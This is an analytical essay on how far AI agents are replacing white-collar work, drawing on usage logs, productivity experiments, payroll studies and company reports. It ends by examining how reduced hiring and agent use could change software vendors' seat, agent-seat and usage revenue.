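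He then gave the same reasons economists would for why the jobs might survive. The first was the bottleneck argument, that people would spend less time on menial administration and more on judgement, which creates more value. The second was that cheaper execution would let companies try many more ideas at once, which amounts to claiming that demand for knowledge work is elastic. He added that earlier efficiency gains had mostly made everyone busier.

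The host objected that Suleyman's February sentence was about white-collar work in general and did not distinguish tasks from sub-tasks. Suleyman repeated the distinction and said it had perhaps been "too nuanced even for the Financial Times". But he added that in the longer term, whether a few years or twenty, AI would automate more and more of the work, including whole jobs and roles.

Okemwa (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears*, treated the interview as a reversal, but Suleyman denied that his views had changed. He is right about the wording, because he did say "tasks" in February. But he was then talking about most or all professional tasks, while in June his examples were emails, slides and work that is "quite rote". This matters because the bottleneck argument depends on there being valuable tasks that agents do badly. If agents match people at nearly every professional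 task, few such tasks remain, and the distinction between tasks and jobs protects workers much less than Suleyman suggested. His longer-term view has been consistent. In January 2024, Fortune reported him describing AI as a labour-replacing tool over the long term.

He has not become more cautious about capability. *No, you can't make Claude or ChatGPT 'suffer'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in December 2026 he expected models to exceed human performance by 2028 at the latest.

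He bases this on a trend he described on Decoder. Over 15 years, he said, developers had applied about a trillion times more computation to essentially the same kind of model, and performance had risen steadily with each tenfold increase. He expects the next few increases to bring AI level with people on many more tasks, as he says happened with coding in the six months before he spoke.

The host doubted that coding was a good guide to other knowledge work. A programmer can see immediately whether a program runs, but a lawyer finds out much later whether a brief was any good. Suleyman answered that good code also has to be maintainable and be what the customer wanted, and no automatic test can check that. Conversation has no automatic test either, yet chatbots became good at it by learning from real use. His own measure was the daily briefing that his AI assistant prepares from his messages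 and documents, which he considers better than what his chief of staff can produce.

It is a fair example of an agent doing a task well without replacing the job, since Suleyman evidently still has a chief of staff.

### Why organisations may set the pace

Dario Amodei of Anthropic also expects short timelines. But James Manyika, a Google executive who spent much of his career at the consultancy McKinsey, told Platformer that jobs are harder to automate than Silicon Valley tends to assume and that the process will be slower than other AI companies predict. He has studied the subject for about a decade, though Google sells both AI and office software by subscription.

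Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make the fullest case for slow change in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep growing quickly, but they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society changes. They point to bottlenecks such as regulation, professional norms, inertia inside organisations and political opposition. Kapoor and Narayanan made an earlier version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compared AI to electricity and the internet, technologies that were transformative but still "normal".

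Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Some AI executives expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases soon. A sceptic replies that the bottleneck is clinical trials, which last for years, rather than drug discovery. Kapoor and colleagues agree and then ask how to make trials faster. They criticise both those who ignore bottlenecks and those who want to preserve them. Law may have a similar bottleneck, since an agent could draft a filing in minutes but the court would still take months to hear the case.

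Kapoor and colleagues also doubt the trend that Suleyman relies on. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. Results like this have tended to go out of date quickly, and they plan to repeat the tests with better models.

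An O-ring task protects jobs because the product is worthless without the people who do it, whereas an organisational bottleneck protects them only until companies reorganise. That delay still has value. A company that needs a third fewer accountants over fifteen years can wait for people to retire, while one that needs a third fewer in eighteen months has to dismiss them. A slower change also gives new tasks more time to appear.

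Slow reorganisation mainly protects jobs in existing organisations. A new company that sells finished tax returns, made by agents and signed by a few accountants, has no old departments to reorganise. If customers move to it, the older firms' slowness won't protect their staff. Regulators and cautious customers can still hold such a company back, so the pace of change probably varies a lot between licensed professions and work that anyone may sell, such as market research.

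### What happened to scientists' time

Science is a useful place to look for bottlenecks, because scientists use AI heavily and much of their work is knowledge work. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) combined about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, a list of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of that time back into research.

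Of the scientists, 44% said their main bottleneck had shifted to a later stage of the work over the previous two years, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), for which Annelies Gamble interviewed Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study. Nearly a quarter said physical experiments or data collection now held them up, and the share was closer to a third in the physical sciences and engineering. About 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

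Checking took up some of the savings. Of the scientists who saved time, 88% spent more than a tenth of it verifying the AI's output, and nearly half spent more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours a week, a quarter is an hour and three-quarters. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's terms, this checking is a new task for people, and Codreanu expects it to last at least through the medium term because replication and expert judgement are central to science.

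An OpenAI study, *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), suggests that people intervene more often when a task needs their expertise. The researchers analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academics who use ChatGPT. The academics asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise.

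These findings fit the bottleneck argument well, but the time savings are the scientists' own estimates, and companies that sell AI ran both studies. Manyika co-wrote the Google paper. More importantly, science is close to a best case for keeping jobs. There is no limit to the number of questions worth asking, and a laboratory with grant money for five researchers has little reason to dismiss two because the other three work faster. An insurer with a fixed number of claims has a reason to cut staff when its employees work faster.

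The late stages of scientific work are also unusually hard to hand over to agents. Codreanu told Gamble that AI should speed up discovery most in fields where researchers can test ideas entirely on a computer. Most office work happens entirely on a computer, and its late stages are mainly reviews, approvals, meetings and signatures. Some of these catch expensive mistakes and would keep people employed for as long as agents make such mistakes. Others exist out of habit, and an employer can drop them far more easily than a biologist can skip an experiment.

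## What has happened to white-collar work so far?

Through June 2026, American payroll data showed no sign of mass job losses from AI. It did show employers hiring fewer young people into the occupations where AI can do the most, and that gap has widened since late 2022. Economists still disagree about how much of the gap AI caused.

The evidence comes from usage logs, experiments, payroll data and companies' own accounts. Usage logs show which tasks people give to AI, but not what happens to their jobs. Experiments measure time saved, mostly with tools that are now old. Payroll data show how many jobs there are, but not why jobs disappeared, and companies may give reasons that make them look good.

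### Which tasks people hand to AI

Anthropic's Economic Index uses logs of how people use its Claude models to classify conversations as automation or augmentation. In automation, the user hands Claude a task and adds little, or only asks for adjustments to the result. In augmentation, the user and Claude work through the task together.

Augmentation and automation are about equally common on the Claude.ai website. PPC Land reports that augmentation made up 52% of conversations in November 2025 and 53% in February 2026. Automation is more common among businesses that connect Claude to their own programs, and Anthropic classed 77% of those uses as automation in September 2025. That is unsurprising, since a program can send Claude work, such as a batch of invoices, when nobody is there to discuss it. The business figure fell sharply by February 2026, but PPC Land attributes the drop to a change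 in classification.

In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) rated how much each conversation left to Claude's judgement, on a scale from 1 to 5. Users left more to Claude in Claude Code, the agent that programmers use, than in chat or Cowork, Anthropic's product for office tasks. This was true for 26 of the 31 kinds of output, and the average difference was 0.37 points. About two-thirds of the difference arose because people delegated the same tasks more fully. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but a single instruction in Claude Code. The gap persisted when Anthropic compared conversations that used the same model, so the product probably matters as well as the model's ability. Staff may therefore delegate more of the same work when their companies move them from chatbots to agents.

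People in well-paid occupations seem to stay more involved when they use AI. Claude wrote about a third more per turn on tasks from higher-wage occupations, but users also took about 50% more turns. Anthropic takes this as a sign that AI assists these workers more than it displaces them. That may be right for now, but it reflects how people choose to work, and their employers may choose differently.

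Anthropic also matched about 9,700 people's Claude usage with their survey answers. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year, but only 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job. They worried more about junior colleagues, and over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing their job within a year above 60%. The respondents were frequent Claude users, and 30% worked in computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers, so their answers are weak evidence about office staff in general.

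*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent check using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who received free access to ChatGPT. An AI model judged 789,768 of about 1.67 million English chats to be work-related, and the researchers matched these to O*NET, a database of the tasks in each American occupation. Only 0.4% of occupations showed AI use for at least three-quarters of their tasks, compared with 4% in a similar earlier calculation using Anthropic's data.

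Many of the WildChat conversations used models as old as GPT-3.5, and none include a company's systems, so 0.4% is surely too low for late 2026. Even at ten times that figure, AI would be far from doing most of the tasks in most occupations. The chats also don't show how well the AI did the work. To study that, Somerstep and colleagues gave an agent invented workplace requests, with and without a simulated user to guide it. With guidance, the agent was better at finishing the workflow but made more errors in the individual steps.

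### How much time AI saves

Experiments can isolate the effect of AI by giving the tool to some workers and not to similar ones. One of the largest in ordinary office work, by Eleanor Dillon and colleagues in 2025, covered 7,137 people at 66 companies and randomly gave some of them Microsoft's Copilot inside their Office programs. In the second half of the six-month trial, those who used it spent about two fewer hours a week on email, which is about 5% of a working week. The researchers detected no change in the number or mix of tasks that people did. Because the colleagues of those given Copilot mostly carried on as before, the trial could not capture what happens when a company reorganises around AI. Some of the researchers worked for Microsoft.

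Studies of programmers have produced more varied results. In trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, covering 4,867 programmers, those with an AI coding assistant completed about 26% more tasks, with a wide margin of error. METR, the evaluator that measures time horizons, found the opposite in 2025. It asked 16 experienced programmers to work on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and decided at random which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19% longer with AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. When METR tried again with newer tools, the results suggested a speed-up, but METR considered them unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to submit tasks that they might have to do without AI.

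Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer support workers at a software company that introduced an AI assistant gradually. Workers with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour. The least experienced gained about twice that, and the most experienced gained little. The study was published in a journal in 2025, but the assistant dates from 2020 and 2021. Earlier experiments on short tasks found larger effects. In 2023, professionals with ChatGPT finished writing tasks about 40% faster, and programmers with GitHub Copilot finished an exercise about 56% faster. Somerstep and colleagues point out that such controlled experiments cover only one occupation at a time.

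A 100-person support team that becomes 15% more productive could handle the same problems with 87 people. Whether the employer cuts the other 13 jobs depends on how much more work customers bring, and none of these experiments lasted long enough to tell.

In the support study, AI helped beginners most. An assistant that coaches beginners makes them worth hiring, but an agent that does their work gives employers a reason not to hire them. Payroll data suggest that employers have been behaving as if they had such an agent.

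### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms that employ over 26 million Americans. The study was first released a year before its August 2026 revision, which follows the firms that appeared in those records throughout January 2021 to June 2026. The sample contains between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. The economists ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how far a language model could automate their tasks, and divided them into five groups.

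Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Employment in the most exposed group grew more slowly, by about 4%, but that is far from mass replacement.

Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. This left their employment in the exposed jobs 19% lower than if it had grown at the same pace as in the others. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap. By contrast, among home health aides, whose physical and personal work AI barely touches, employment has grown most for the youngest workers, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monthly dashboard.

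The 19% corresponds to a small loss of jobs across the whole sample. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. The missing young workers therefore amount to at most about 1.2% of everyone in the sample, too few to have much effect on a company that sells software to these firms.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also checked whether young workers were losing jobs or failing to get them. Since 2022, both hiring and departures have slowed across ages and occupations. Among young workers, departures fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed, so the gap comes from hiring rather than dismissals. However, they cite one study that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed college-educated workers in California.

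The kind of AI use seems to matter too. Using Anthropic's index, the economists scored each occupation on how much people used Claude to automate its tasks and how much they used it to assist with them. An occupation one standard deviation higher on automation had about 10% less employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds. The difference was under 4% for people aged 26 to 30 and small for older groups. Assistance was not linked to slower growth, and for workers over 40 it went with slightly higher employment. This is the study's best clue that AI is involved, because a general downturn for young people would not obviously hit automated occupations hardest. But the scores depend on Claude's own sorting of its users' conversations, which may not match how employers use AI.

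Base pay barely diverged between exposed and unexposed occupations. Bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid office jobs, are missing from the data.

### Is it really AI?

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet suggested that rates, rather than AI, might explain why occupations exposed to AI did worse. Other economists have pointed to remote work, which may make firms reluctant to hire beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations using firms with records going back to 2018. They compared the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, controlling for each explanation in turn.

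| What the comparison allows for | Employment gap, ages 22–25 (percentage points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Share of job adverts offering remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Whether people can do the job remotely | −17.3 | −25 to −9 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| Interest rates, remote adverts and degrees together | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

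Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap. The occupations most sensitive to them include construction, which has little exposure to AI. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked. The economists admit their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected office work.

Pandemic hiring explains only part of the later fall. Exposed occupations did unusually well during the pandemic, when people could do many of these jobs from home. Relative to the least exposed jobs, young people's employment in them rose by about 13 points from its 2018–2019 level to a peak in mid-2020, and has since dropped by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that drop, which reversed the pandemic gain, came by late 2022. The other 17 came later and are hard to explain as a return to normal. Excluding technology firms,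 which hired heavily in the pandemic, doesn't change the result much.

Offshoring is harder to test, because payroll data don't record whether a lost job moved abroad. Jobs that people can do from home are the easiest to offshore, so offshoring should affect those most. But the gap between jobs more and less exposed to AI also appears in occupations that mostly cannot be done remotely, such as bank tellers and receptionists. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that outsourcing and remote work do not fully explain the gap. Lambert and Schindler, however, found that controlling for remote work considerably weakens the link with AI. They used job adverts and online professional profiles rather than payrolls, which may explain the disagreement.

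The most serious objection is that education may explain the gap. Allowing for education halves the gap and leaves a range that includes zero. Graduates may have struggled for reasons other than AI, such as poor teaching in the pandemic. Young graduates' advantage over school leavers in avoiding unemployment is at its smallest since the late 1970s, according to work by Alexander Cline and Barış Kaymak at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, summarised by All4Ed (2026). The main reason is a decades-long decline in how quickly graduates find jobs, which began well before AI.

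But adjusting for education may also remove some of AI's real effect. Language models are good at the knowledge universities teach from books, so graduate occupations tend to be more exposed. The economists therefore treat the two estimates, 9 and 18 points, as the ends of a range. Among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, the most exposed shrank and the least exposed grew, which a problem specific to graduates would not explain.

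I worry more about whether ADP's customers resemble the country. They lean towards larger firms, and towards manufacturing and wholesale. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups of young workers was about 13 points in the ADP sample but about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and that smaller gap could be chance. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the new revision, traces the discrepancy mostly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to changes in how the government weights its survey. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen also report there that estimates comparing workers within the same firm have become more sensitive to how they are set up. They call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

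In Denmark, by contrast, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or hours in any of 11 exposed occupations. They surveyed about 25,000 workers in 2023 and 2024 and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They then compared chatbot users with non-users, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with ones that did not. The data were precise enough to rule out effects larger than about 1%. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time. The study's method is strong because it observes who used the tools, whereas the American study infers exposure from job titles. However, it covers the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, before agents could do much, and a comparison of existing workers could miss people whom employers never hired.

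### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, published a larger estimate. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million (4.5%) fewer than the roughly 33.4 million it would have if the trend from 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to people employers never hired.

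The drop of 700,000 was observed, but the 1.5 million depends on extending a 15-year growth trend for seven more years, and there is no strong reason why office employment had to follow it. Counting from April 2023 also favours the AI explanation. ChatGPT was five months old, very few companies could have reorganised around it, and many were still undoing their pandemic hiring. The researchers caution that interest rates and pandemic hiring may account for some of the gap. Unlike Brynjolfsson and colleagues, they do not isolate AI's effect by comparing exposed and unexposed workers of the same age.

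In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job adverts in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while it hardly moved in the economy as a whole. Adverts are an imperfect guide, because AI makes them easy to write and employers may now post jobs that they don't much intend to fill. Still, like the payroll data, they suggest that the damage is to entry-level jobs in work exposed to AI.

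### What companies report

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude, including law firms, manufacturers, hedge funds and start-ups. According to Neely's *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (2026), two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because AI had eliminated it. Most of the reduction in hiring came from companies that expected to grow without the extra staff they would once have needed. About a third came from leaving posts empty after people resigned.

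Some individual cases are drastic. One company deployed an agent that checks documents against its approval rules and cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. Another decided it could do without junior analysts because its executives could now query its databases themselves with AI.

Outside suppliers did worse than employees. Nine of the companies cut outsourced work, such as software development, customer service and legal services, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account of the study. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that contractors, particularly those abroad, were affected first. This fits the benchmarks, which suggested that agents can more easily replace work bought by the piece than the work of a company's own staff. It also complicates the offshoring explanation, because AI was taking work away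 from offshore contractors at these companies. Some of the job losses may therefore be happening in places that American payroll data don't cover.

Huxiu also reports that among AI uses with a clear benefit, 55% raised output, 19% cut costs, and only 7% directly benefited employees. One executive found that staff would not reveal how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week walking their dogs. If that is common, managers know less than they think about how much of the work AI is doing, and some savings that could lead to job cuts are hidden.

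Anthropic chose the companies for variety, so two-thirds is not an estimate for the whole economy. The companies are also all Anthropic's customers, and Anthropic, which sells AI, has an interest in hearing that AI lets companies grow without laying anyone off. The pattern does match the payroll data, which come from a different source. It also matches what the finance chief of ServiceNow, a software firm that also sells this kind of efficiency, told investors in October: "we're able to not hire as many people".

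Anthropic's own report, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), says that by August its interactive agents were logging six hours of work for every hour an employee worked. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which relays the Guardian's account of the same report, junior staff fell from nearly 30% of technical hires to 9% after March 2025, and employees spend about 22% of their time managing agents. The Guardian quoted outside researchers who questioned the motives behind the report and its framing, given that it appeared shortly before a possible stock market listing.

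The junior share of hiring can fall while the number of juniors hired rises. If a company goes from hiring 30 juniors among 100 technical people a year to 36 among 400, the junior share falls from 30% to 9%, but the company hires more juniors than before. The hiring figure is therefore better evidence that Anthropic wants a different mix of people than that it needs fewer. Similarly, a ratio of six agent hours to one human hour doesn't mean that agents do six-sevenths of the work. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week just to read everything their agents write.

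Outright job cuts have mostly been in customer support. Marc Benioff said in 2025 that Salesforce had reduced its support staff from about 9,000 to about 5,000 because AI agents now handled many customer questions. Salesforce sells those agents, so the announcement also promoted its own product. The company said it had moved some of the staff to other jobs.

In early 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an assistant built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 full-time support workers. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting customer service workers again so that customers could always reach a human, but it did not return to its old size. It had largely stopped hiring in 2023 and let its workforce shrink as people left. About a third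 of the reductions in Anthropic's interviews happened the same way.

These cases show that agents can replace a large part of a support department, and that a company can take this too far. We can't tell from them how often either happens, because a company that tried agents and kept all its staff has little reason to announce it.

### Tasks, hours or jobs?

None of this supports the claim that AI has replaced most knowledge work, in any of the three senses of "replace". AI now does some of the tasks in many office jobs, but the logs show very few occupations in which people use it for most of their tasks. The measured savings in working time range from about 3% among Danish chatbot users to about a sixth for the scientists who reported saving nearly seven hours a week. Employers are probably hiring fewer beginners in exposed work because of AI, but they have rarely dismissed people for that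 reason.

Reduced hiring can still shrink a workforce substantially if it continues for several years. Suppose an office of 1,000 people loses 15% of its staff each year to resignations and retirements, and replaces only two-thirds of them. It would have 950 people after one year and about 774 after five, a cut of more than a fifth without any redundancies. In any single year, the change would look like a slightly weak labour market.

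The evidence also lags behind the technology. The payroll data end in June 2026 and the Danish surveys in 2024, and the best experiments tested assistants that answer questions or suggest code. Agents' scores on tests of office work rose steeply during 2026, but companies take more than a few months to change how they staff a department. So although the figures above are good evidence of how chatbots affected office work, they are weak evidence of how agents will affect it.

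## How would fewer workers change a software firm's revenue?

A company that hires fewer people needs fewer licences when its software contracts come up for renewal. How much its suppliers then lose depends on what else they sell. A supplier's revenue from one customer has three parts:

revenue = (human seats × seat price) + (agent seats × agent seat price) + (usage × price per unit)

A unit of usage can be an hour of computing, an action such as updating a record, or a finished result such as a resolved customer query. The seat argument is about the first part of the formula, and the usual reply is that agent seats or usage will grow enough to make up for the loss.

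### Three ways to lose money

The most obvious loss is a fall in human seats because the customer employs fewer people.

Seats can also fall while everyone keeps their job, because people need to log in to each system less when agents work across several of them. The research firm Gartner (2026) calls this "agentic arbitrage". An agent could also write a program that replaces the application. The customer would then cancel the contract, and all three parts of the formula would drop to zero.

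A software firm's profit can also fall while its revenue stays the same. Many firms that sell agents' work pay a developer to use its AI model. Suppose a firm charges customers $1 per task and pays the developer 50 cents. If the developer raises its price to 70 cents and competition keeps the firm from raising its own, the firm's gross profit (revenue minus the direct cost of providing the service) falls from 50 cents to 30 cents per task.

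### One customer, 4,000 fewer workers

In a hypothetical example, a company pays a software vendor $30 a month for each of its 10,000 office workers, or $3.6 million a year. If agents take over enough of the work for the company to cut 4,000 jobs, the vendor loses $1.44 million a year in revenue. At $100,000 per worker, the company saves $400 million a year in wages, though it has to pay for the agents and for people to check their work.

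To get back to $3.6 million from seats alone, the vendor would have to charge $50 a month for each of the remaining 6,000 workers. Few customers would accept a two-thirds price increase at one renewal, but a slow decline in seats is much easier to cover. The office in the previous section that replaced only two-thirds of its leavers shrank by 5% a year, and a vendor could make up for that by raising its price by about 5.3% a year.

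A vendor can also move the remaining workers to a more expensive product. Microsoft's E5 bundle of Office and security software costs $60 per user per month, and its newer E7 bundle, which adds the Copilot assistant and tools for managing agents, costs $99, according to the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft (2026). A customer that went from 10,000 E5 seats to 6,000 E7 seats would pay about $7.13 million a year instead of $7.2 million, so Microsoft would lose almost no revenue. But Directions on Microsoft expects E7 to appeal mainly to heavy users of AI, and Copilot adds computing costs that ordinary Office use does not.

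The vendor's other option is to charge for the agents' work. To recover the missing $1.44 million, it would need 0.36% of the wages saved. That share is the same however many jobs go, because it is one worker's licence, $360 a year, divided by one worker's pay. If each worker had used ten such programs, the ten vendors together would need 3.6%. The share is higher where wages are lower. For a contractor abroad who earns $15,000 a year, one licence is 2.4% of pay.

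Replacing lost seat revenue with the same amount of usage revenue would not restore all the lost profit. An agent may run a model dozens of times to fill in one spreadsheet, and the vendor pays for inference on every run, so its costs rise with usage revenue. If seats earn a gross margin of 80% and usage earns 50%, replacing $30 of seat revenue with $30 of usage revenue would reduce gross profit from $24 to $15.

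| | Seat revenue | Usage revenue | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cuts | $3.60m | none | $2.88m | 80% |
| After the cuts | $2.16m | none | $1.73m | 80% |
| Usage replaces the lost revenue | $2.16m | $1.44m | $2.45m | 68% |
| Usage replaces the lost profit | $2.16m | $2.30m | $2.88m | 65% |

The vendor needs about $2.3 million of usage revenue, or 0.58% of the saved wages, to earn as much gross profit as before. I have assumed that the vendor's costs fall in proportion when 4,000 people leave. If they hardly fall at all, it needs nearly $2.9 million.

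Including agents in a flat seat price is riskier still. If a $30 seat costs $6 to serve and each agent task uses $1 of computing, a worker who runs 24 tasks a month eliminates the gross profit on that seat. When Dwarkesh Patel and Dylan Patel interviewed Nadella, he responded to this point by describing a subscription as a right to a certain amount of consumption, which sellers can divide into tiers. *Microsoft Enables Consumption Billing By Default For Copilot Business* (Millward, 2026) reports that Microsoft now does something similar for smaller businesses, whose Copilot subscription covers everyday AI work while long agent tasks can cost extra.

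Cheaper models would help a vendor, and model prices can fall quickly. The cost of OpenAI's o3 model dropped by 80% in two months, according to *Will Agentic AI Disrupt SaaS?* (Crawford, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2025). But the vendor's rivals get the same discount and may pass it on to customers.

A vendor can't count on earning the 0.58% share that would largely offset its lost seats, because the customer has no reason to pay it for saved wages unless its agent did the work. If several suppliers offer equally good agents, competition will push the price towards the cost of running them, however much the replaced workers earned. A vendor can charge more only if its agent does something the others can't, perhaps because the vendor has better data or knows the customer's approval rules.

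Agents that bypass the program can hurt the vendor more than layoffs do. Suppose the same 4,000 people keep their jobs but stop opening the program because an agent looks things up for them. The vendor loses the same $1.44 million, but the customer has no saved wages to spend on a replacement. The vendor would have to charge for the agent's access to the data instead.

### Seats for agents

Microsoft argues that agents will need seats too. At an investor event in December 2025, Rajesh Jha, who then ran Office and Windows, described a future organisation with more agents than people (Microsoft, *UBS Global Technology Conference*, 2025). Many of the agents would have an identity, a mailbox, an entry in the address book and a computer, and would join meetings. "All of those embodied agents are seat opportunities," he said. Holmes and McLaughlin, in *Microsoft Wants to Sell Software Subscriptions—to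 AI Agents*, presented the idea as a way out of their paradox about selling automation by the seat.

Selling seats for agents could more than make up for the seats a vendor loses when a customer cuts staff. In a Business Insider example relayed by the technology site dev.ua, a company with 20 employees and 20 licences cuts its staff to 10 and gives each of them five agents, so it could then be paying for 50 seats. In the larger example above, the vendor would need to sell only 4,000 agent seats at $30 to make up the lost revenue, fewer than one for each remaining worker. Nenad Miličević, a partner at the consultancy AlixPartners, predicts the opposite.

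Nadella made a similar claim in November 2025. He told Dwarkesh Patel that Microsoft's per-user business would become "per user and per agent", and that the company should work out what every agent needs, such as a computer, an identity and security. Office, now a set of tools for people, would become "an infrastructure business in support of agents doing work".

An agent may not need a full-priced seat. Much of the price of a person's seat pays for an interface of menus, pages and buttons designed for people. An agent can work on the files directly, and Nadella himself said that this would use less computing than operating a screen as a person does.

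Agents are also hard to count for licensing, because an employer can give one agent the work of five, which it can't do with clerks. If each agent cost $30 a month, customers would run fewer, busier agents, and the same would happen at any price high enough to matter.

Microsoft has already tried charging per agent. The preview of Agent 365, its product for keeping track of a company's agents, included 25 trial licences that customers assigned to agents. The licensing consultancy SAMexpert described the terms as one agent, one licence. When Microsoft launched the product in May 2026, it licensed people instead, at $15 per user per month, as Licensing School's *Agent 365 GA announcement* (2026) explains. In July, Microsoft (2026) told customers that agents "do not require their own licenses" and that one licensed person can manage a fleet of agents with no fixed cap.

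Under these terms, agent revenue again depends on the number of people. Suppose the company in the example has 200 people looking after the agents that replaced 4,000 workers. Licences for those 200 would bring in $36,000 a year, or 2.5% of the lost $1.44 million. Licensing all 6,000 remaining workers, which is closer to what Microsoft recommends for companies that use agents widely, would bring in $1.08 million, or 75% of the loss. That revenue would also shrink if the company cut more jobs.

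Jha's idea is still possible. SAMexpert notes that Microsoft has long sold an "unattended" licence for bots that run Office with nobody present, so customers do sometimes pay for a machine to use software. Microsoft also says there are no usage charges for Agent 365 "yet". But Agent 365, its first large product for agents, is weak evidence for agent seats, because Microsoft had a strong incentive to charge per agent and chose not to.

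Microsoft does charge for an agent's computer. Some agents need a full Windows desktop, such as those operating an old program they can't access any other way, and Microsoft rents them a virtual one for $0.40 an hour. An agent that used one for 160 hours a month would cost $64, slightly more than a person's E5 seat. At that rate, a vendor could replace the lost $1.44 million if agents used 900 hours of computer time a year for each departed worker, a little over half of a 1,600-hour working year. Agents often finish in minutes what takes a person hours, and many don't need a desktop at all, so actual use would probably be much lower. Part of this usage revenue also pays for the machines.

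### Could rivals supply what agents need?

Rivals can already supply most of what Nadella listed. Amazon, Google and Salesforce all sell platforms for building agents, and Microsoft (2026) acknowledges that each platform may have its own console and record of the agents on it. Any cloud company offers storage.

Microsoft wants companies to use its software to oversee all of these agents together. By November 2026, organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, and Microsoft was issuing identities to agents built on rival platforms, including those of Anthropic and OpenAI. These identities let a company see who is responsible for an agent, limit what it can access and shut it off. Basic identity comes free with a Microsoft cloud subscription, and only the more advanced security and monitoring need the $15 licence, so the number of registered agents is a poor guide to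 revenue. Agents also do not yet outnumber people among Microsoft's customers, since Jha reported more than 400 million paid Office seats a year earlier.

Microsoft's advantage is that its customers' employees already have their mail, documents and logins in its systems. Those systems also include tools for finding and preserving records in a lawsuit, which Jha said Microsoft had spent 15 years developing. An agent that works with those employees has good reason to use the same systems. Nadella expects people and agents to work side by side for a long time, but he accepted that it might become more efficient for agents to work only with other agents, and that a model developer might generate the software they need on the spot. He argued that such agents would still need storage, identity and a record of what they did, but Microsoft would then have a much smaller advantage.

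Few other software firms could give the same answer. A company that sells an online task board has no computers to rent to agents and doesn't manage its customers' logins.

### Would the market grow as it did with the cloud?

Nadella argues more broadly that AI will expand the market, as the move to the cloud did. That move brought Microsoft smaller customers and also revenue that had gone to other firms. Companies had been buying storage hardware from firms such as EMC to hold the documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing program. Once SharePoint moved to the cloud, they paid Microsoft for the storage instead. Nadella said he had not realised how much they had been spending on storage.

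For AI, the equivalent of that storage budget is spending on wages and outsourcing, which is much larger. AI agents may also bring in new customers, such as a five-person shop that could never afford a market analyst but might pay for a few hours of an agent's work each month.

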